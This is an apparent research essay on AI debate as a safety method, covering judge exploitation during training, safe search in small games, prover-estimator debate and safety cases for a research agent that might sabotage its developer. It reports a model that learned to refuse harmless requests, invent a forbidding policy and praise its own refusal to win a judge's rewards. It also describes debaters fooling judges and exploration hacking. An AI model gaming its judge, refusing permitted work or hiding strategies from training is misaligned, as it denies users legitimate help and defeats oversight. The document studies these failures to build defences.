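Training can exploit a judge more thoroughly than selection, because it can find statements the original model would almost never write. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. They then trained other models to score highly with the smaller judges and checked the results with the reference judge. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge.

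| Judge used for training | Agreement with the reference judge | Effect on the reference judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| 8 billion, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Worst results of the three reasoning lengths |
| 8 billion, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the longest reasoning |
| 8 billion, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
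| 8 billion, reasoning learned without examples from the reference judge | 86.0 | Stayed low, as with judges that did not reason |

A judge's agreement with the reference on ordinary examples poorly predicted how well it would hold up in training. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 for agreement, slightly below the 14-billion-parameter judge, yet the models trained against it earned high reference scores.

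Those high scores were misleading. The researchers read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The model had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them and then praise its own refusal. The reference judge kept rewarding these answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this behavior. On a separate creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

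Longer reasoning by the judge thus ruled out simple exploits and left ones that also worked on stronger judges. The experiment had no opposing debater, who might have pointed out that the policy was invented. But an opponent who can expose a trick still has to convince the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports two further tests that used the correct answers to set Bob's reward. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for accuracy, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth.

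### Searching against one judge and facing another

Consulting a reasoning judge at every step takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each model and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. Arcadia Alignment needed about 50,000 verdicts per question, so it used a judge that answered in a single word. A debater may therefore have to search with a judge that uses little compute and then face one that reasons for longer.

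In the game between Alice and Bob, debaters trained under the hasty judge would both mislead. If the careful judge then replaced the hasty one, either debater could gain 20 percentage points by arguing honestly instead, so their strategies would no longer be an equilibrium. Until one of them switched, the careful judge would hear two misleading arguments, and longer reasoning would help only if the judge could work out the answer without relying on them.

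The mismatch can also hurt a debater with a good case. In the example with tricks, a debater who picks the best of 64 drafts submits a trick 47% of the time. A final judge who recognises tricks would reject it, even though most of the drafts were correct. The debater could instead use the cheap judge to narrow the drafts to four, then ask the careful judge to choose. All four would be tricks only about 0.4% of the time, so the final choice would almost always be correct.

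Making the low-compute judge more like the final one also reduces the mismatch, but it can help debaters find weaknesses that the two judges share. Liu and colleagues' models fooled the reference judge only when the training judge had learned from examples of the reference judge's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory avoids the problem by assuming that debaters can simulate human judgements accurately.

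Zhang and colleagues propose saving computation on verdicts with a program that decides which cases need a reasoning judge. They train it for the worst mixture of cases within a set distance of the training data. This protects against moderate changes in the questions, but debaters who adapt to the program could learn to write statements that it sends to the non-reasoning judge.

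## What a safety guarantee for search in debate would require

Safe subgame solving protects a poker player because the rules fix the payoffs, and the program can list the opponent's possible hands and calculate how much each could win against the blueprint. A small game about publishing arguments has the same three features, so it shows what a safety guarantee could do for a debater. Changing one feature at a time shows what a real debate would lose without that feature.

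### A critic who cannot see the flaw

An author has an argument that is sound or flawed with equal probability, and only she knows which. She can withdraw it, for a payoff of 0, or publish it. If she publishes, a critic can accept the argument, in which case she gains 1, or challenge it, in which case she gains 2 if it is sound and loses 2 if it is flawed. The critic's payoff is always the negative of hers.

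Let *c* be the probability that the critic challenges. A sound argument earns the author 1 + *c* on average, so she always publishes it. A flawed one earns her 1 − 3*c*, which is better than withdrawing only if *c* is below 1/3. At equilibrium, the critic challenges a third of the time and the author publishes a third of her flawed arguments. The critic then expects the same payoff from accepting as from challenging, and the author's average payoff is 2/3, which is the value of the game.

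Suppose the critic's blueprint challenges half the time. The author's best response is to publish only sound arguments, which earns her 3/4 on average, so the critic's exploitability is 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12.

Suppose the critic uses unsafe search and assumes that authors publish only a sixth of their flawed arguments. Six out of seven published arguments would then be sound, so he would expect to lose 1 by accepting and 10/7 on average by challenging. He therefore never challenges. An author who publishes every argument then earns 1 each time, and the critic's exploitability rises to 1/3. If he had instead assumed that authors publish half their flawed arguments, he would have challenged every time, which is just as exploitable.

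The resolving gadget avoids this mistake but does not improve on the blueprint. Against the blueprint, a published argument earns the author 3/2 if it is sound and −1/2 if it is flawed. The critic can keep the payoff for a sound argument from rising only if *c* is at most 1/2, and the payoff for a flawed one only if *c* is at least 1/2, so the gadget returns the blueprint's *c* = 1/2.

Reach-maxmargin solving also counts the author's gift, which is the payoff she gives up by publishing a flawed argument instead of withdrawing it. Against the blueprint, this gift is 1/2, so the critic can let her payoff from publishing a flawed argument rise to 0. The margins are then 1/2 − *c* for sound arguments and 3*c* − 1 for flawed ones. The smaller margin is largest when *c* = 3/8, which lowers exploitability to 1/48. Solving again from this new blueprint would lower it to 1/192.

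| Critic's strategy | How often he challenges | Author's best average | Exploitability | Cases that end with a flawed argument accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, or resolving | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/12 | None |
| Unsafe search | Never | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 3/8 | 11/16 | 1/48 | None |
| Equilibrium | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/9 at equilibrium, but up to 1/3 |

The last column is for an author who plays a best response. She has many best responses to the equilibrium critic, because she earns the same from a flawed argument whether she publishes or withdraws it.

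### Low exploitability does not mean few errors

At equilibrium, the critic accepts a flawed argument in one case in nine, and a quarter of the arguments he accepts are flawed. The blueprint critic is more exploitable because he challenges too many sound arguments, but he accepts no flawed ones from an author who plays a best response.

In this game, the critic loses no more by accepting a flawed argument than by accepting a sound one, so a developer who wants fewer errors has to change the payoffs. If the author lost 8 instead of 2 when a challenge succeeded, she would publish a ninth of her flawed arguments at equilibrium, and the share of cases ending in error would fall from 11% to about 5%. A search guarantee would still be useful in the new game, but the developer could not use it to decide which payoffs to set.

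### A fixed verdict that the debaters can predict

So far, the judge has ruled correctly on every challenge. Suppose instead that the judge misses a quarter of the flaws that the critic challenges and rewards the author as if those arguments were sound. The author then loses only 1 on average when the critic challenges a flawed argument. At the new equilibrium, the author publishes half her flawed arguments and the critic challenges half of what he sees. Flawed arguments survive in 16% of cases, up from 11%. If the judge missed more than half the flaws, the author would publish everything, the critic would never challenge, and a flawed argument would survive in half of all cases.

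Training can also amplify a judge's errors. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a small number of wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what a model learns. They also find cases where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge. Systematic errors are especially dangerous because debaters can exploit them. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

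Developers can at least keep the judge fixed, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did throughout training. Alice's reward was the share of eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob received the rest. But the researchers also had to penalise long critiques, because in early tests Bob's critiques kept getting longer and he soon won almost every debate. With such penalties, the two rewards no longer add up to a constant. Li and Huang's certificate includes a term for changes in the total payoff, so a penalty of limited size weakens the guarantee without removing it.

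A debater that searches must also predict the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge misses a quarter of flaws, but the critic searches as if the judge misses none. The critic solves this predicted game exactly and challenges a third of the time, when he should challenge half the time. The author can then publish everything and average 5/6 in a game whose value to him is 3/4. The critic's exploitability is therefore 1/12, as high as the original blueprint's, and more search would not reduce it.

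If the predictions were never wrong by more than δ, the damage would be at most 2δ, as with minimax search. But nobody can check the predictions for everything the debaters might write, and tests on a sample of debates only estimate the average error.

### What the opponent might know

The critic in the example has only two cases to consider, but a real opponent might know of a flaw in any step of an argument, or of none, and nobody can list all the possibilities. A debater could train a sampler like the one Ataraxos uses for hidden Stratego pieces, but the training would require examples labelled with what each debater knew. If those examples contained no knowingly flawed arguments, the sampler would never sample that case and the critic would stop challenging.

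A fixed reference policy can limit the damage from a bad sampler. Suppose the critic again believes that authors publish only a sixth of their flawed arguments, but is now penalized for KL divergence from his blueprint. With a penalty weight of 1, he challenges 39% of the time, and his exploitability falls from 0.083 to 0.03. With a weight of 0.2, he challenges 10% of the time, and his exploitability rises to 0.23. The right weight depends on how wrong the sampler is, which the critic does not know.

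Sometimes neither debater knows where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take far too long. Bob therefore knows that one of Alice's claims about the ranges is false but cannot say which. This is called an obfuscated argument. A better model of Alice's private knowledge would not help Bob, because she does not know which claim is false either.

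Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express this uncertainty. Each round has four steps:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the current claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The next round breaks that claim down further. Alice gains, and Bob loses, if the new probabilities show that she was right about the direction of his error.

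In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice cannot find a claim where his probability is far off, so she gains little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average payoff with computation comparable to hers. His strategy comes from an algorithm that repeatedly tests his probabilities against Alice's attempts to find errors in them. The required computation grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims per step. Going from two claims to ten multiplies their bound by more than 80 million, so each step has to involve only a few claims.

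### Limits on what the opponent could win

Safe search also requires knowing how much the opponent could win against the blueprint. In the example, one line of algebra gives this amount, but in debate someone would have to train an adversary against the frozen debater, which gives only a lower bound on it.

Suppose the critic instead aims for the payoffs of good play, 4/3 for a sound argument and 0 for a flawed one. With these exact values, maxmargin solving finds the equilibrium. If a weak adversary leads the critic to estimate 2/3 for sound arguments, it challenges only a sixth of the time and is exploitable by 1/6, twice as much as the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm's bound on exploitability, twice the largest estimation error, still holds, but here it is 4/3, which is more than the exploitability of any strategy in this game.

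A debate protocol can sometimes supply a limit without any adversary. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Bob samples a claim to check. Suppose Alice says that a majority of published papers support some conclusion, and puts the share at two thirds. If there is no such majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting the conclusion. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts as supporting it, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported one, even if he doesn't know which ones they are.

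If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, one false claim could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore makes Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this sensitivity. It is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If an argument needs all its claims to be true, ρ is the number of claims.

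Bob's check continues through *d* levels of claims until a human can judge the last one directly. If ρ is the limit at every level, a wrong answer loses with probability at least

1/ρᵈ

whatever Alice does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64 per run. About 293 runs would catch a wrong answer with 99% probability, whereas a tree with 99 claims per step has about 970,000 claims at the bottom. Extra computation at inference time therefore buys a known amount of assurance, which few uses of search in debate can offer.

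The guarantee covers each question separately, and Bob does not have to adapt to Alice's strategy. But in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over a set of questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. In the example with 64, being right 99% of the time takes at least 63 judgements when ρ is exactly 4 at every step.

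These results assume that the human judgements are always right. If judges wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once in 293 runs, so a rule that rejects any answer after a single loss would reject almost everything. The developer could instead compare how often honest and dishonest debaters lose. But Alice chooses how to break down her claims, and if she can steer the debate towards false claims that judges usually accept, more runs may not expose her.

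### One consistent and accurate strategy

A debater that starts a new search for every statement may also mix choices from different equilibria, like the player in the matching game with two situations. Suppose a public coin flip decides whether the critic reviews a published argument on Monday or Tuesday. One equilibrium strategy is to never challenge on Monday and to challenge two thirds of the time on Tuesday, and another is the reverse. If his Monday search finds the first strategy and his Tuesday search finds the second, he never challenges and his exploitability is 1/3.

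DeepStack's stored payoff limits prevent this, but a debater that keeps only the transcript has no such record. Starting every search from the same reference policy makes large contradictions less likely. Prover-estimator debate discourages some of them directly, because Bob, the estimator, loses when his probabilities in one round conflict with those in the next.

The arguments can also be inconsistent. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define a word differently in separate branches, so that each branch looks valid but the whole argument is invalid. A judge who sees only the last claim might miss this. Cross-examination can help by penalizing contradictions between branches, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

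Even a consistent strategy may not be accurate enough. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if neither player could gain as much as

ε/ρᵈ⁺¹

by changing strategy, in an equilibrium where Alice commits first and Bob responds. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 0.02, the theorem guarantees only that she is right more than 90% of the time, but it requires a gap below 0.00008 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. That is far smaller than the gap that Gemp and colleagues' solver left with only three styles of argument to consider.

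The theorem also requires that an honest Alice can both answer every smaller claim and give a stable argument on all but about one question in 12,800. An argument is stable if small errors in those claims rarely change the conclusion. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

In principle, a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked, since Bob can keep it low when she is often wrong. But this works only if Bob plays close to his best response, because a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice get as high a payoff as an honest one. Measuring the payoff precisely enough would also be hard. If payoffs varied between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, a standard error of 0.00008 would require about 1.6 million debates.

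A more modest alternative is to compare each new strategy with the blueprint before adopting it, and keep the blueprint if an adversary could win more against the new strategy. In the publishing game, this check would reject unsafe search, because the author's best average rises from 3/4 to 1. Li and Huang's certificate works in a similar way, but it needs the opponent's exact best response to the end of the subgame. If a debater used a trained adversary instead, it could still accept a harmful update that the adversary failed to exploit.

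### Where search fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. Their argument rests on four claims:

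1. Debate training has brought the system close to an equilibrium.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Search could provide evidence about the first claim. Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating how much reward further exploration should bring by sampling many answers from a trusted model and choosing the best. They also suggest training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If either method finds much better play, training has not reached equilibrium.

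Failing to find better play is weaker evidence. The main danger they see is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reward. Such a model might also leave those strategies out of its drafts, in which case searching the drafts would not reveal them. This is one reason to sample from a separate, trusted model, although a weaker trusted model may be unable to find the strategies.

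Search also creates a gap in the argument, because evidence that training has converged applies to the trained model, and a model that searches plays a different strategy. A safety theorem could close this gap. In a two-player zero-sum game, the total that the two players could gain by changing strategy equals the sum of their exploitabilities, so if search raised neither debater's exploitability, the system would be at least as close to equilibrium by this measure as it was without search. Without such a guarantee, the developer would have to test the debaters again with search turned on.

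The second claim depends on the judge and the rules, so better search cannot establish it. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each path. Search might bring a real debate closer to that process's result, but the result could still be wrong if the simulated humans share a bias. The sampling protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* would strengthen this part of the case for questions that can be broken down suitably, again assuming accurate judgements.

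For the third claim, the sketch relies on training the system every few steps while it works, which is not enough if a single error could be disastrous. For such settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the system could generate many candidate actions and put them through a similar process before acting. They think this might be enough to support the third claim, but only part of the fourth. However, picking the highest-scoring candidate would carry the same risk as best-of-N sampling.

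Repeated debates can also screen the finished work. The sketch uses a research paper only if it passes all of several debates. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate and a sound one has a 90% chance. If the results are independent, five debates let through only 0.03% of false papers but reject 41% of sound ones. But if the judge tends to miss some kind of error, a false paper with that error may pass every debate.

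The fourth claim is mostly about the setting. It assumes that effective sabotage would take many harmful actions and that each error could be as harmful as possible. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes ten errors on average, so a developer would have to show that ten errors are not enough for effective sabotage. Lower exploitability would help only if it reduced the number of errors. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety case this way with current techniques.

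### When the blueprint is poor

Even a perfect safety theorem guarantees only that search will not play worse than the blueprint. If the critic's blueprint never challenges, every argument earns the author 1, whether sound or flawed. Any challenge would raise what the author earns from sound arguments, so the resolving gadget rules it out. Reach-maxmargin does too, because publishing a flawed argument is now the author's best action and she makes no gifts. Both methods leave the critic with an exploitability of 1/3, the maximum in this game.

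The same is true of any critic who challenges less than a third of the time. If a critic always challenges, Reach-maxmargin would lower its exploitability from 1/3 to 1/12. So in this game Reach-maxmargin can correct a critic who challenges too often but not one who challenges too rarely. Good estimates of the equilibrium payoffs would correct both, but the critic would have to trust them.

Training may well produce a poor blueprint. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. They started with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used stronger models to judge the final claims. They ran up to 100 training rounds, updating the estimator after every round and the prover after every fifth, so the prover received at most about 20 updates.

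The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model barely changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the prover's reward was close to zero. In one debate by the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the original claim, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%.

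Guan and Hou say the agents collapsed into uninformative or exploitative strategies, but these measurements suggest that the prover had hardly learned anything. They attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way these models learn. Small models, shallow debates and noisy judgements could also explain it. They also trained the estimator directly on the judges' labels for the smaller claims instead of making it compete for the prover's reward, so the experiment did not test the zero-sum game in the theorem. They do not consider their result a refutation of prover-estimator debate. Whatever the cause, a guarantee for search relative to such a blueprint would be worth very little.

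*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* shows that training can go much better with stronger models and a simpler form of debate. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell as the model learned to fool the judge.

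Carro and colleagues tested whether learning had settled by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles. These results are encouraging, but they do not measure exploitability, because every opponent came from the same training run. Training an adversary against a frozen Alice would be a harder test. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy on mathematics rose but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.
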